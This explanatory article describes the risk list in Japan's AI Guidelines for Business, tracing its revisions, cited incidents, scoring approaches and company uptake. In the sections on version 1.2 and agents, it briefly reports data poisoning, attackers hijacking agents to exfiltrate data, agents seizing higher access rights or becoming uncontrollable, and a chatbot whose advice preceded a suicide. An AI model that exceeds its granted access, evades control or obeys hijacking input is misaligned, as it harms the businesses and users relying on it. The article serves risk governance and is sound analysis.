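# The risks listed in Japan's AI Guidelines for Business

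## What are Japan's AI Guidelines for Business?

Japan's AI Guidelines for Business are a non-binding document on how organisations can use artificial intelligence and control its risks. The economy ministry (METI, short for Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry) and the communications ministry (MIC, short for Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications) published the first version on 19 April 2024 and have revised it three times since, most recently in March 2026. The guidelines apply to companies and public bodies that develop, provide or use AI in any field. There is no fine for ignoring them, but existing laws, such as those on personal data and copyright, still apply. Part of the appendix lists examples of AI risks.

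### The older documents

Much of the material is older than 2024. Japan proposed a set of principles for AI research and development at a meeting of G7 ministers in Takamatsu in April 2016, and over the next six years MIC and METI produced the three sets of guidance that they later merged. METI's press release for the finished text, *AI Guidelines for Business Ver 1.0 Compiled* (2024), lists them: MIC's AI R&D Guidelines (2017), MIC's AI Utilization Guidelines (2019), and METI's Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles (version 1.1, 2022). The two MIC documents set out principles, one for people building AI systems and the other for people using them. METI's was more practical, giving companies goals for organising their own oversight of AI and invented cases to show how a firm might reach them.

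The guidelines are based on the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, which the Cabinet Office issued in March 2019. These principles rest on three values. Dignity means that people use AI as a tool and do not become dependent on it or controlled through it. Diversity and inclusion means that people of different backgrounds can each pursue their own well-being. Sustainability means that AI helps to reduce social disparities and environmental damage. The Cabinet Office also called on businesses to write and follow their own principles for developing and using AI. According to MIC and METI's *Outline of “AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.0”* (2024), the three sets of guidance served as reference material for doing so.

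### Why the ministries merged them

The newest of these documents dated from January 2022, ten months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Generative AI (AI that produces text, images, sound or code) then quickly reached the general public and brought problems that had been rare with earlier AI, such as convincing false information and intellectual property infringement.

On 26 May 2023 the AI Strategy Council, a government advisory body led by Matsuo Yutaka of the University of Tokyo, issued a tentative summary of AI issues. According to MIC's *Result of Solicitation for Opinions on the “(Draft) AI Guidelines for Business”* (2024), the council saw a need to consider revising the existing guidelines, and MIC and METI responded by working on merging them into a single, easier text for a wide range of businesses. 飯野 (2024), a METI official, recalled in *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について* that the council wanted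 both to promote AI and to have "guardrails" against its risks.

The other push came from international talks that Japan was leading. Japan held the G7 presidency in 2023, and after the leaders' summit in Hiroshima that May, the group began the Hiroshima AI Process to work out international rules for generative AI. By December the process had produced a policy framework with guiding principles for everyone involved with AI, plus further principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop the most advanced systems. Companies follow all of this voluntarily. Since February 2025 they have been able to report on how they apply the code, and the OECD publishes their answers. By March 2026, 25 organisations had reported, nine of them Japanese companies, according to the current edition of the guidelines, MIC and METI's *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (2026).

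### How they drafted the text

Each ministry had its own panel. MIC used its Conference toward AI Network Society, under Sudo Osamu of Chuo University, and METI set up an expert group under Watanabe Toshiya of the University of Tokyo. Working groups of mainly practitioners sat below the panels, and the ministries also consulted about 100 experts from companies, research, consumer groups and other parts of civil society. According to the timeline in MIC and METI's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.0版）概要* (2024), a draft came out in December 2023. The ministries received 3,947 public comments on it between 20 January and 19 February 2024. The two panels discussed the results of the comment period on 14 March, and on 19 April the ministries presented the text to the AI Strategy Council and published it as version 1.0.

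MIC and METI stress that government did not lead this work alone. The range of people they consulted partly supports this, but the ministries acted as the secretariat and compiled the text themselves. Only 24 days passed between the end of the comment period and the meeting that discussed nearly four thousand opinions. METI did publish the ministries' replies to the comments, in Japanese, alongside the finished guidelines.

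### How the guidelines are organised

The ministries split the guidelines into a main text and an appendix. The main text, roughly 40 pages in English, covers what they call the "why" (the kind of society AI should serve) and the "what" (the principles businesses should follow to get there). The appendix covers the "how" and is several times longer. In the English version, MIC and METI's *AI Guidelines for Business Appendix Ver1.1* (2025), the notes on contracts start on page 163.

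Part 1 of the main text defines terms. Part 2 is for every reader and contains the three values, the ten common guiding principles, the material from the Hiroshima AI Process and advice on AI governance within an organisation. Parts 3, 4 and 5 are for developers, providers and business users respectively. A company that only uses AI could read Parts 1, 2 and 5, but the ministries advise it to read the parts for developers and providers too, because many problems pass from one business to another.

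MIC and METI's *Outline of “AI Guidelines for Business Appendix Ver1.2”* (2026) lists the appendix's nine sections. Appendix 1 explains how AI systems work and gives examples of their benefits and risks. Appendix 2 covers governance and includes columns on what 11 organisations do, among them NEC, Toshiba and the city of Kobe. Appendices 3 to 5 expand on the advice for each kind of business, and Appendix 6 covers contracts. The last three sections, which exist only in Japanese, are a checklist with a worksheet, a fictional case that runs through all three kinds of business, and a comparison with foreign frameworks. The ministries do not expect any business to carry out everything in the appendix. They favour a risk-based approach, in which a business matches its effort on each safeguard to the severity and likelihood of the harm.

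### Developers, providers and business users

MIC and METI sort businesses by what they do with AI. An AI developer builds AI models or systems, an AI provider offers them to others as part of a product or service, and an AI business user uses them in its own work.

One example in the appendix is a convenience store without staff. Company X is the AI developer because it creates an image-recognition system for such stores, which involves collecting data and training and testing a model. Company J, which runs a convenience-store franchise across Japan, is the AI provider because it builds the system into a service. The service calculates the price of what each customer takes and charges the customer's digital money at the exit. The stores that use this service are the AI business users. Customers are "non-business users", and the guidelines are not addressed to them.

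Suppose the system starts charging people for things they have put back on the shelf. Under the guidelines, the stores should already have a help desk for complaints, and they should tell Company J when conditions in the shop change. Company J should have checked beforehand whether real stores differ from the conditions Company X had in mind. Company X should have trained the model on representative data and kept records good enough to explain its own part in the failure. The guidelines give each business separate advice and ask them to cooperate because no single business sees the whole problem.

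The roles describe functions, and one company may fill several. In another example, a corporate group develops a recruitment AI, provides it to its own subsidiaries and uses it to screen applicants, so departments of the same group fill all three roles. The boundaries between roles are not always sharp, and a provider or business user that retrains a model should also look after the safety of that training. The definition of a developer in MIC and METI's *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.1* (2025) covered building a system, but under Version 1.2 developers also have to maintain and improve their models after release.

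The guidelines do not cover two groups, non-business users and data providers. Non-business users include people who use AI outside work, such as a student using a chatbot at home, and people who don't use the system but may benefit or suffer from it, like the applicants in the recruitment example. The ministries protect them only indirectly, through what they ask of businesses. Data providers are the companies and individuals that supply data for AI. The ministries put the responsibility on whoever develops, provides or uses the AI, as the holder of the data. Governments and municipalities count as businesses, so the guidelines do cover them.

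### The ten common guiding principles

The ministries wrote ten principles after looking for common elements in the older Japanese documents and in foreign ones, including the OECD's recommendation on AI, the EU's ethics guidelines and the risk management framework of the US standards institute, NIST.

| Principle | What businesses should do |
|---|---|
| 1. Human-centric | Respect human rights and dignity, avoid manipulating people, and act against over-reliance on AI and against disinformation |
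| 2. Safety | Avoid harm to life, body, mind, property and the environment, and keep AI under human control |
| 3. Fairness | Try to remove harmful bias, and judge whether the bias that remains is acceptable |
| 4. Privacy protection | Obey the law on personal information and publish a privacy policy |
| 5. Ensuring security | Stop outsiders from altering or halting an AI system, and keep up with new kinds of attack |
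| 6. Transparency | Keep logs, and tell people that AI is in use and what it can and cannot do |
| 7. Accountability | Appoint a responsible person, keep documents, and settle who answers for what |
| 8. Education/literacy | Train staff and help others to understand AI |
| 9. Ensuring fair competition | Help to keep the market open to new AI businesses and services |
| 10. Innovation | Work with universities and other partners, and make systems compatible with each other |

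Under the guidelines, each business should put the first seven principles into practice itself and work with the rest of society on the last three. The last three are covered in less detail, with only one sentence on fair competition.

Transparency and accountability are easy to confuse, and other countries distinguish them differently. MIC and METI use "transparency" to mean providing information, which need not include source code or algorithms. They use "accountability" only for taking responsibility, including legal responsibility, and for the arrangements that make this possible, such as the ability to trace where data came from.

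The guidelines add points for each role to the common principles, and the ministries label each point with a code. For instance, "D-2) i" is the first point for developers under principle 2, safety, and concerns proper training data. Developers have the most points, 13 (one of them a repeat), because they can change the model itself. Providers have 11 and business users have seven. Principles 1, 8 and 9 have no extra points for any role, so businesses just follow the common text for those.

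The ministries do not rank the ten principles, which they admit can conflict. A developer that pursues accuracy may harm privacy or fairness, and one that focuses on privacy may reduce transparency. The ministries advise developers to decide such cases in light of the business risks and the effects on society. This leaves much to the judgment of the company, which has an interest in the outcome.

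### Extra provisions for advanced AI

Part 2 also includes twelve principles from the Hiroshima AI Process for "advanced AI systems", meaning the most capable foundation models (large general-purpose models that others build on) and generative AI systems. Several go further than the ten common principles. Organisations should look for risks before release and throughout a system's life, watch for vulnerabilities and misuse after release, and report publicly on the system's capabilities and limits. They should share information about incidents with each other and with governments. They should also protect the system against insiders as well as hackers and, where feasible, develop watermarks or similar techniques that let people recognise AI-made content.

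The remaining principles concern governance policies, safety research, work on global problems such as climate change, technical standards, and the protection of personal data and intellectual property. The twelfth is about responsible use and digital literacy.

In version 1.0 the ministries addressed this material to businesses involved with advanced AI. In version 1.2 they ask every business involved with AI to follow it, though only "when and as relevant and appropriate", and they acknowledge that some points can apply only to developers. The change probably adds little for a shop that uses a chatbot, apart from the twelfth principle. Developers of advanced systems should also follow the Hiroshima code of conduct, which the appendix covers in its section for developers.

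### Versions

The ministries call the guidelines a "living document" and plan to keep updating them as the technology and the international discussion develop. The Japanese company TIMEWELL lists four versions on its blog: 1.0 (19 April 2024), 1.01 (22 November 2024), 1.1 (28 March 2025) and 1.2 (31 March 2026). The English translation of version 1.1 is dated 4 April 2025, but the title page of the original, MIC and METI's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.1版）* (2025), confirms the March date. Version 1.2 is the first since Japan passed the AI Promotion Act in 2025, and the first to define AI agents, systems that sense their surroundings and act on their own to reach a goal. TIMEWELL searched the main text of version 1.1 for the term and did not find it.

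## Which risks do the guidelines list, and how has the list changed?

The risk list fills several pages of Appendix 1. It had 15 headings in version 1.01, from late 2024, and has had 21 since version 1.1. The ministries briefly explain the risk under each heading, often with a real incident, but do not name the companies or people involved.

### The 2024 list

The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *AI Guidelines for Business Appendix Ver1.01* (2024) lists eight risks of AI in general and seven that emerged with generative AI.

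| Group | Risk | Example of what can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI in general | Bias and discrimination | A recruitment system prefers men |
| | Filter bubbles and echo chambers | Social media recommendations surround people with views they already hold |
| | Loss of diversity | Everyone uses the same model in the same way, and opinions converge |
| | Inappropriate use of personal data | A company passes on data about job seekers without telling them clearly |
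| | Harm to life, body and property | A self-driving car crashes, or a triage system ranks patients unfairly |
| | Data poisoning | A hostile group teaches a chatbot to repeat hate speech |
| | Unexplained ("black box") decisions | A card company cannot explain how it sets credit limits |
| | Energy use | Data centres multiply and consume more power |
| Generative AI | Leaks of confidential information | An employee types secret source code into a public chatbot |
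| | Misuse | Criminals fake a daughter's voice and demand a million dollars in ransom |
| | Hallucination | A chatbot invents a lawsuit against a real person |
| | Blind trust in false information | A lawyer cites a precedent that does not exist |
| | Copyright | An AI image resembles a work in the training data |
| | Professional licensing | A chatbot gives legal or medical advice reserved for licensed people |
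| | Reproduction of bias | People believe biased answers, and the bias becomes fixed |

The ministries also link each risk to one or two of the ten common guiding principles. Some of these links are weak. For example, copyright comes under safety, presumably because that principle covers harm to property.

The line between the two groups is loose, and the ministries draw it differently in Appendix 2, their governance advice for managers. There, they treat leaks, misuse and the reproduction of bias as risks of all AI, and only hallucination, blind trust, copyright and licensing as specific to generative AI. Appendix 2 also has a third group, risks from poor organisation and management. A company may not realise that a product it sells contains AI, or its internal rules may not cover AI. It may adopt AI unevenly for lack of planning, or never decide which tasks staff should do and which AI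 should do. These are practical problems for a firm that only buys AI from others, but the ministries have never moved them into the main list.

### The cases behind the list

Several of the anonymous cases match well-known incidents closely enough to be identified. The guidelines often omit how these cases ended, and the outcome can change what a reader should learn from them.

The recruitment case shows how bias can get into a system without anyone intending it. An IT company trained a model on ten years of résumés, nearly all from men, and the model learned to favour men. The company tried to correct this but gave up because other kinds of discrimination could appear. The company is apparently Amazon, whose experiment Reuters reported in 2018. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, so the case is better evidence of how bias arises than of harm to applicants.

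In the credit card case, social media users reported that a woman got a lower credit limit than a man with the same income. A financial regulator asked the company to justify its algorithm, and the company could not explain how it worked. The details fit Apple Card, which Goldman Sachs issued. New York's Department of Financial Services investigated and reported in March 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination, although it criticised the card's customer service and lack of transparency. The ministries' account ends with the company's failure to explain the algorithm, so a reader could easily conclude that the algorithm was sexist. The case does support the ministries' narrower point that a company that cannot explain its algorithm struggles to defend itself, even if it has broken no discrimination law.

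The main privacy case involves a Japanese recruitment service that used AI to predict which students would drop out of a selection process or turn down a job offer, and gave the predictions to employers. It did not explain this clearly to the students, and for a time its terms did not provide for passing on their data with consent. The service is apparently Rikunabi DMP Follow, which Recruit Career closed in August 2019. Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission issued recommendations to the company that month and again in December. In version 1.01, MIC and METI wrote that the service had violated both the Act on the Protection of Personal Information and the Employment Security Act. From version 1.1 onwards, they mention only criticism of its lack of transparency, which understates a case where the regulator stepped in twice.

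Hallucination arises because a language model composes likely-sounding text without checking it against the facts. In the guidelines' example, a cast member of a TV programme sued for defamation after discovering that a generative AI had falsely said they were being sued for embezzlement and had made up the complaint. This looks like *Walters v. OpenAI*, although Mark Walters is a radio host. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the company warned users about errors and the journalist who received the false answer did not believe it. Version 1.2 of the guidelines, published ten months later, still includes the case but doesn't mention the ruling. A company that relied on the guidelines alone might overestimate its legal exposure, at least in the United States.

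People can also spread false information because they believe it. The American lawyer who cited a non-existent precedent apparently did so in *Mata v. Avianca*, where a judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in June 2023. Others spread false information deliberately. Somebody used generative AI to make a picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, and fake accounts posing as news organisations shared it. According to the ministries, the average stock price briefly fell by more than 100 dollars. They add that company accounts have spread false reports of accidents and disasters by mistake.

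### Copyright and Article 30-4

The example for intellectual property is a foreign class action in which artists argued that an image generator sometimes produced pictures similar to the works it was trained on. The ministries explain in a footnote that Japanese law treats training on works and generating pictures separately.

Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act covers training. It lets anyone use a copyrighted work without permission, to the extent necessary, if the purpose is not to "enjoy" the ideas or feelings in the work or to let others enjoy them. Information analysis is the standard example. A developer that copies a million illustrations to train a model wants statistical patterns, so it normally needs no licence. The permission does not apply if the use would unreasonably harm the copyright holder's interests, an exception the ministries leave out of their footnote.

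The ordinary rules on infringement apply at the generation and use stage. Output infringes copyright only if it is similar to an existing work and depends on that work, meaning that the resemblance is not a coincidence. A company can therefore train a model lawfully and still infringe copyright with what the model produces. A business user can also infringe by publishing a picture made with someone else's model.

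The ministries refer businesses to the Agency for Cultural Affairs' July 2024 checklist, which also covers rights holders and ordinary users. In version 1.1 of the guidelines, the ministries widened the heading from copyright to intellectual property in general and warned that AI-written text and program code can also infringe rights.

### The 2025 reordering

Version 1.1 replaced the division between general and generative AI with one between technical risks, which arise mainly from AI systems, and societal risks, which already existed but which AI may also cause or amplify. The ministries consulted several existing schemes, including NIST's risk management framework and a book on AI governance by Habuka Hiroki. They still call the result tentative. This is how it stands in version 1.2:

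| Class | Subcategory | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Learning and input | Attacks such as data poisoning |
| | Output | Biased or inconsistent outputs; hallucination and other errors |
| | After the response | Black-boxing and inadequate explanations |
| Societal | Ethics and law | Inappropriate use of personal information; accidents that endanger life; discriminatory outputs; excessive dependence; misuse |
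| | Economic activities | Infringement of intellectual property; financial loss; leaks of confidential information; unemployment; concentration of data and profits; infringement of professional qualifications |
| | Information space | Disinformation and misinformation; harm to democracy; filter bubbles and echo chambers; loss of diversity and inclusion; reproduction of bias |
| | Environment | Energy use and environmental load |

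Six headings were new in 2025: discrimination in triage, excessive dependence, financial loss, unemployment, concentration of data and profits, and harm to democracy. Two of these cover material that had been under other headings. Triage had been part of the heading on harm to life, and the democracy example, in which campaigners used a personality quiz to target advertisements at voters, had been under personal data.

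The other four risks did widen the list. The ministries' examples of excessive dependence are companies that let AI alone decide whom to hire and people who become psychologically dependent on chatbots. Financial loss could come, for example, from a claim for damages after a company's AI has seriously infringed someone's rights. On concentration, the ministries note that a few developers may collect most of the data and profits, while countries with minority languages lack good AI in their own language. On unemployment, they cite a labour ministry study group, which expected AI to lighten workloads but also recorded worries about job losses and inequality.

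No single company can do much about some of these risks. In version 1.1, MIC and METI say that they have included risks that need a response from society as a whole, and that businesses do not have to address everything at once.

The new classes are easier to use than the old ones because it no longer matters whether a system counts as generative. They are uneven, though, with four technical risks and 17 societal ones. Some placements are also debatable. Accidents are listed as societal, for example, but most people would call it a technical failure if a self-driving car crashed because its software misjudged the road.

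In version 1.2, the ministries moved discriminatory outputs from the technical risks of the output stage, where they had been listed with biased outputs, to the societal risks under ethics and law. The Oh-Ebashi Newsletter (2026), from a Japanese law firm, attributes the change to the need for legal and ethical judgment, since technical characteristics alone cannot determine whether something is a risk. A model that recommends different products to men and women is statistically biased, but whether it discriminates depends on what is at stake. The recruitment case also moved to the societal risks. The ministries removed the separate heading on triage, which kept the total at 21.

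### What version 1.2 added

Version 1.1 covered the risks of AI agents in a single footnote, according to which agents might make accidents, dependence and unemployment more complex and more serious. It did not cover physical AI, which the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications now defines as a system that senses its surroundings, works out how to achieve a goal set by humans, and acts without human intervention. Self-driving cars and warehouse robots are examples.

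A first draft of the new risks appeared in *AI事業者ガイドライン更新に向けた論点* (2025), a paper by the secretariat of AIガバナンス検討会, an expert group on AI governance. It listed 11 risks for agents and eight for physical AI, and illustrated most of them with an incident. In one, an industrial robot mistook a man for a package and killed him. Much of this evidence came from older technology. For example, the paper illustrated the risk of agents misusing their tools with a voice assistant that ordered expensive goods after hearing a child at play. Such cases make a risk plausible but are weak evidence of how often today's agents go wrong.

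The ministries did not keep these as separate lists. In the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版）別添（付属資料）* (2026), the new material is spread across the existing headings:

- Under hallucination and other errors, an agent may order goods that nobody wanted or delete files. A footnote adds that human monitoring alone may be too slow when AI systems interact with each other at high speed, and suggests looking into systems that monitor one another.
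- Under attacks, agents and physical AI have more inputs and more outside connections, which gives an attacker more places to strike.
- Under leaks, an attacker may exploit a weakness to take control of an agent and make it send internal data outside the company.
- Under black-boxing, the complexity of these systems makes faults harder to trace and repair.
- Under misuse, code-writing AI and agents make it easier to produce malware and code for breaking into networks.

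Another footnote concerns agentic AI, in which several agents work together. The risk is that a company's AI may connect with other AI over the internet and become uncontrollable. This is the listed risk closest to the fear that people could lose control of AI. It is also one of the older ideas in the list, as the secretariat had suggested borrowing it from MIC's 2019 AI Utilization Guidelines.

Spreading the material on agents across the list keeps it short but loses some detail. The final list has no separate entries for agents that seize higher access rights, impersonate other AI systems, or store false information in memory and act on it later, all of which the draft listed separately. A company that wants to know what is different about agents has to read all 21 headings and pick out the relevant lines.

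Other additions have little to do with agents. The heading on excessive dependence now includes automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's judgment so much that one stops checking it. This matters because many companies rely on a final human decision as their main safeguard, which doesn't work if the person approves whatever the system suggests. The same heading now includes the case of a user who died by suicide after following a chatbot's advice, and students who avoid thinking for themselves by handing in AI-written essays. Under personal information, the ministries warn about cameras and voice recognition that record bystanders. They also note that hallucination can have benefits, since an unexpected image may give someone an idea and some research suggests that hallucination can improve predictions in drug discovery.

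Further changes are likely. Members of the expert group have suggested other ways of dividing the list, such as separating security risks from safety risks, or risks that the law regulates from those it does not. A working group on risks is preparing the next update, due in March 2027.

### How the ministries want people to read the list

The ministries caution that the listed risks are typical examples, not a complete list, and that some are hypothetical. The English version says that the development, provision and use of AI "should not be inhibited" because of them. The Japanese original, in the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.01版）別添（付属資料）* (2024), says more mildly that the existence of these risks is not in itself a reason to hold AI back. In both versions, the ministries want companies to weigh the risks against the benefits and then use AI actively to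 become more competitive.

The guidelines end the discussion by adding one more risk, outside the 21. They state that "being concerned about risks too much is also a kind of risk", because a business may do nothing until every danger is gone or it has a perfect safeguard. They give no real case of a company that suffered this way.

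## How is a non-binding list meant to work, and do companies use it?

The guidelines are soft law, meaning norms the state publishes to influence behavior without penalties, so they reduce harm only if companies choose to follow them.

### Why the ministries chose soft law

The main argument for a non-binding list is that it can be updated quickly. The two ministries can revise the guidelines themselves, whereas the Diet, Japan's parliament, has to pass every change to a statute. According to METI slides from July 2025, the ministries revise the guidelines about once or twice a year, with no fixed timetable. They collected suggestions for version 1.2 in October 2025 and published it in March 2026. A bill to amend the AI Promotion Act of May 2025 was still an outline in late November 2026.

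Soft law can be late too. Version 1.1, published in March 2025, dealt with the risks of AI agents only in a footnote, and proper advice came a year later. In spring 2025, about 70% of businesses in a PwC survey cited by AIガバナンス検討会, the expert panel on AI governance, were introducing agents or considering it.

The ministries also prefer voluntary effort because the same text has to serve organisations as different as a carmaker, a hospital and a town hall. They therefore set the aims and leave most of the methods to each organisation.

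Companies must still follow existing law, including the rules on privacy and copyright. The panel's chair, Hirano Susumu of Chuo University, explained in December 2025 that rules for particular industries stay with the ministry that knows the industry best. The minutes, *ＡＩガバナンス検討会（第28回） 議事概要* (総務省 [MIC], 2025), also record a suggestion by Fujimoto, an MIC official, that the guidelines could cover the risks common to every industry and refer readers elsewhere for the rest. Version 1.2 already refers financial firms to the Financial Services Agency's principles on model risk, for example.

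Nakagawa, a panel member, wanted the ministries to go further and show which industry laws correspond to each principle. This would help companies, which now have to work out for themselves which parts of the voluntary guidelines the law already requires.

### The governance cycle

In Appendix 2, the ministries describe a cycle for a company's managers to run. The version 1.2 appendix from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications has 14 goals under six headings:

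1. **Analyse risks.** Managers work out what their AI could do for the company and to other people, how the public feels about such uses, and how experienced their own staff are.
2. **Set goals.** The company writes an AI policy or adopts the ten common guiding principles as its own.
3. **Design.** It builds checks into its projects, trains staff and agrees with partners on what information to share.
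4. **Operate.** It keeps itself able to explain how its AI systems are running, and considers publishing what it does.
5. **Evaluate.** It tests whether these arrangements work and considers the views of outsiders.
6. **Analyse again.** It returns to the first step when circumstances change.

In the third step, where most of the practical work happens, the company compares each AI system with its goals to find gaps, then judges how large, widespread and frequent the resulting harm could be. If accepting the risk would be unreasonable, the project team has to reconsider. At least one person from outside the project should take part in the assessment. A gap alone is no reason to stop a project, and the ministries warn managers against using a gap as a pretext for stopping one.

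The ministries illustrate this with fictional companies. In a small one, the technical director reviews every project. In a larger one, a committee must approve every project. A third company, which develops AI for clients, once noticed a risk so late that it had to pay part of the cost of redesigning the system. This last example is the ministries' best argument for voluntary checks, because it illustrates how checking early can save money.

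Companies can also opt out of parts of the cycle. A company whose AI poses only minor risks may decide not to set goals. The ministries expect it to publish that decision and its reasons, but they cannot force it to.

### From a risk to a safeguard

Suppose an engineer at a machine-tool maker pastes a confidential design into a public chatbot. The risk list covers this under leaks of confidential information. The ministries warn that employees may use consumer chatbots without their company's knowledge, especially if the company has no rules on AI. They recommend services with business-grade security for confidential material.

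A table then links the risk to principle 5 (ensuring security) and to the points for each kind of business. The points are general, so the last column adds measures that the secretariat of AIガバナンス検討会 proposed for AI agents in December 2025.

| Business | Points under principle 5 | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Introduce security mechanisms; keep up with the latest trends | Limit the data that the model can consult |
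| AI provider | Introduce security mechanisms; deal with vulnerabilities | Protect passwords and keys; give the system only the access it needs |
| AI business user | Carry out security measures | Check activity logs regularly; keep staff from entering confidential information |

If the design file contains customers' names, principle 4 on privacy also applies. Under it, MIC and METI ask business users to take measures against the "inappropriate input of personal data".

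The machine-tool maker was best placed to prevent this leak, yet principle 5 gives it only one instruction, which amounts to "implement security measures". A manager who uses the table to look up this specific danger therefore finds only a very general instruction. The useful advice is in the description of the risk and in the longer appendix for business users.

With AI agents, it is harder to tell who should do what. Takagi, another panel member, objected that the December draft made developers responsible for guardrails against malicious instructions, although providers need them too. Version 1.2 then listed precautions such as human approval and minimal access rights but did not make clear who was responsible for them, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版 AIエージェントの権限や停止の対策を体系化* (2026), a news report on the next revision. In October 2026 the secretariat proposed dividing the work.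 To stop a malfunctioning agent, for instance, the developer would build in a "circuit breaker", the provider would monitor the whole service, and the business user would decide in advance how to shut the agent down.

### Two ways to score a risk

The risk-based approach requires a company to know which of its risks are large, and many find this difficult. When the secretariat asked businesses about it in 2025, some replied that they had nobody who could analyse AI risks in detail, or that their staff understood the risks too differently to apply one standard. Version 1.1 recommended that companies match their effort to the risk but left the method up to them.

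In December 2025 the secretariat presented two formulas to the panel. The first multiplies severity (how serious one case is) by scale (how widely the effects spread). It can be used without knowing how likely the harm is, and it can include social and ethical effects, but the scores are partly subjective. The second multiplies the loss from one accident by its probability. The result is a sum of money that a company can compare with the cost of a safeguard. But both figures may be guesses, and the secretariat recommended consulting databases of past incidents.

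The two can differ. A hypothetical company might worry about a chatbot leaking client files and a hiring tool unfairly rejecting women. For each risk, it scores severity and scale from 1 to 5 and estimates the probability over a year.

| | Leak of client files | Biased hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 3 | 4 |
| Scale | 2 | 4 |
| **Severity × scale** | **6** | **16** |
| Loss to the company | ¥60 million | ¥20 million |
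| Probability | 10% | 5% |
| **Loss × probability** | **¥6 million** | **¥1 million** |

Under the first formula, the hiring tool is the bigger problem because it affects thousands of applicants. Under the second, the leak is six times as serious, because clients would notice and claim damages, while most rejected applicants would never learn why they failed. But this second ranking reverses if the true chance of a leak is 1%, because the expected loss from the leak then falls to ¥600,000.

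The result depends heavily on whose losses the company counts. In this case it counted only its own, which the secretariat's formula allows. Sakuma, a panel member from the AI Governance Association, broadly supported the proposal but warned that it may not suit violations of outsiders' human rights. He said companies could neglect these violations because they have little effect on short-term sales. He also wanted companies to weigh risks against the expected return from using AI.

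Another member, Yamada, preferred the proposal to list high-risk uses. The secretariat had offered as a model eight areas from the EU's AI Act, including employment and critical infrastructure. Yamada guessed that about 1% of uses are high-risk and admitted that sorting the other 99% would be very hard. His rule of thumb was that AI is relatively safe if a company uses it only with the company's own data and keeps the output in-house. That rule would not cover some harm to employees, such as unfair promotion decisions made with a biased tool.

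Version 1.2 includes neither formula in its explanation of the risk-based approach. The ministries tell companies to consider the purpose of the AI, the people it affects, and the size and likelihood of the harm, but don't explain how to combine these. For methods, they refer readers to a report by Sakuma's association and to the EU's list of high-risk uses. The law firm Oh-Ebashi (2026) describes the resulting practice as sorting uses into levels such as high, medium and low, and planning a response for each. This is easier than applying a formula, but two companies could still assign the same hiring tool to different levels.

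### How many companies use the guidelines?

In autumn 2025, MIC surveyed member companies of five industry bodies, including the Japan Deep Learning Association and the AI Governance Association, and found that 81% knew the guidelines and 46% used them. 日本時事新聞 reported that the figures were 79% and 40% a year earlier. Assuming that every user also knew the guidelines, the share of companies that used them among those that knew them rose from about half to 57%.

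The secretariat also counted the most common uses:

| Use | Responses |
|---|---|
| Writing or updating internal rules | 41 |
| Sharing the guidelines internally as a reference | 30 |
| Reviewing AI risks and picking out the most important | 23 |
| Passing the content on to other companies or departments | 12 |
| Training staff | 11 |
| Negotiating contracts or quality standards | 10 |

Only the third of these clearly involves the risk list. Companies seem to use the guidelines more as a model for their own rulebooks than as a tool for finding risks.

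These figures probably overstate how widely companies use the guidelines. Companies that join an association for deep learning or AI governance already take an interest in the subject, and those that answer a survey about it may be even more interested. The results are therefore weak evidence about ordinary small manufacturers. The two surveys are also hard to compare because the sample changed. According to 総務省's *「AI事業者ガイドラインの普及・浸透及びAIガバナンスの取組状況等に関する実態把握調査」集計結果* (2024), the first survey went to members of three bodies and aimed for about 50 replies. The AI Governance Association was not among them, and adding it may account for part of the rise. Companies also described their own behaviour, and "use" could mean anything from forwarding a PDF to redesigning a product. Neither survey can show whether the guidelines prevented any harm.

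On 7 October 2026 the ministries began a broader survey of local governments and members of 32 industry bodies. No results were available at the end of that month.

Individual cases better show what serious use looks like. LY Corporation, which runs LINE and Yahoo! JAPAN, told the panel in October 2026 that it consults the guidelines when turning abstract policies into internal rules. ASPIC, an association of cloud companies, drew on them for a certification scheme launched in 2026, in which a third party checks whether a service discloses which AI model it uses and whether it trains on customers' input. A company worried about leaks would want to know this before choosing a chatbot. Fujitsu has turned the ten principles into a set of *karuta*, a traditional Japanese card game, to train staff. However, all three organisations are in the technology industry and volunteered their accounts.

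### Complaints and replies

Companies and panel members complained most that the guidelines are too long, that relevant passages are hard to find, that the wording is vague, and that nothing rewards a company for following them. One person said that words like "appropriate" leave readers unsure what to do. Another compared the text to a reference manual, when readers want a procedure. Some also asked for advice on where companies of each size should start, and many wanted the ministries to do more to reach small firms.

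The ministries have addressed some of this. In March 2026 they issued a draft usage guide for organisations that are just beginning to set up AI governance. They also offer a chatbot where users choose their role and a topic, or type a question. It works in several languages, according to Oh-Ebashi. For the version due in March 2027, the secretariat plans to shorten the seven-page introduction and move the company case studies into a separate booklet. The booklet would include more examples from small firms and from businesses that only use AI.

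These changes should make the guidelines easier to read, but they do less to motivate companies to use them. The secretariat's one concrete idea for that in December 2025 was an award for good practice. An award may appeal to companies that already follow the guidelines, but it is unlikely to persuade companies that have never opened them.

The new advice on agents could also add to the burden. Business users would have to check logs and access rights, write procedures for escalating problems and train their staff. 日本時事新聞 commented that this seems to assume users have the IT department of a large company. The secretariat has asked panel members whether any of the advice would be too difficult to follow.

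### The law is getting harder

The AI Promotion Act did not make the guidelines binding. The Act mainly promotes the use of AI. It also lets the government investigate AI service providers and give them guidance, but observers consider these powers weak, according to Jiji Press in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026).

In 2026 the government used the Act as the basis for another piece of soft law, a draft set of principles on training data. According to Japan Today's *Japan urges AI firms to disclose training data to combat IP infringement*, generative AI companies should publish an overview of the programs that collect their data, avoid pirate sites and, under certain conditions, tell rights holders whether a work is in the training data. An artist who finds a similar AI-made picture online might ask while preparing a lawsuit. The answer could matter a great deal in court,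 because an outsider can rarely prove that a picture depends on an earlier work. Companies may still withhold trade secrets and security information. The principles also cover foreign companies that offer AI in Japan, as The Japan Times' *Government urges AI firms to disclose learning data* (2026) reported in August.

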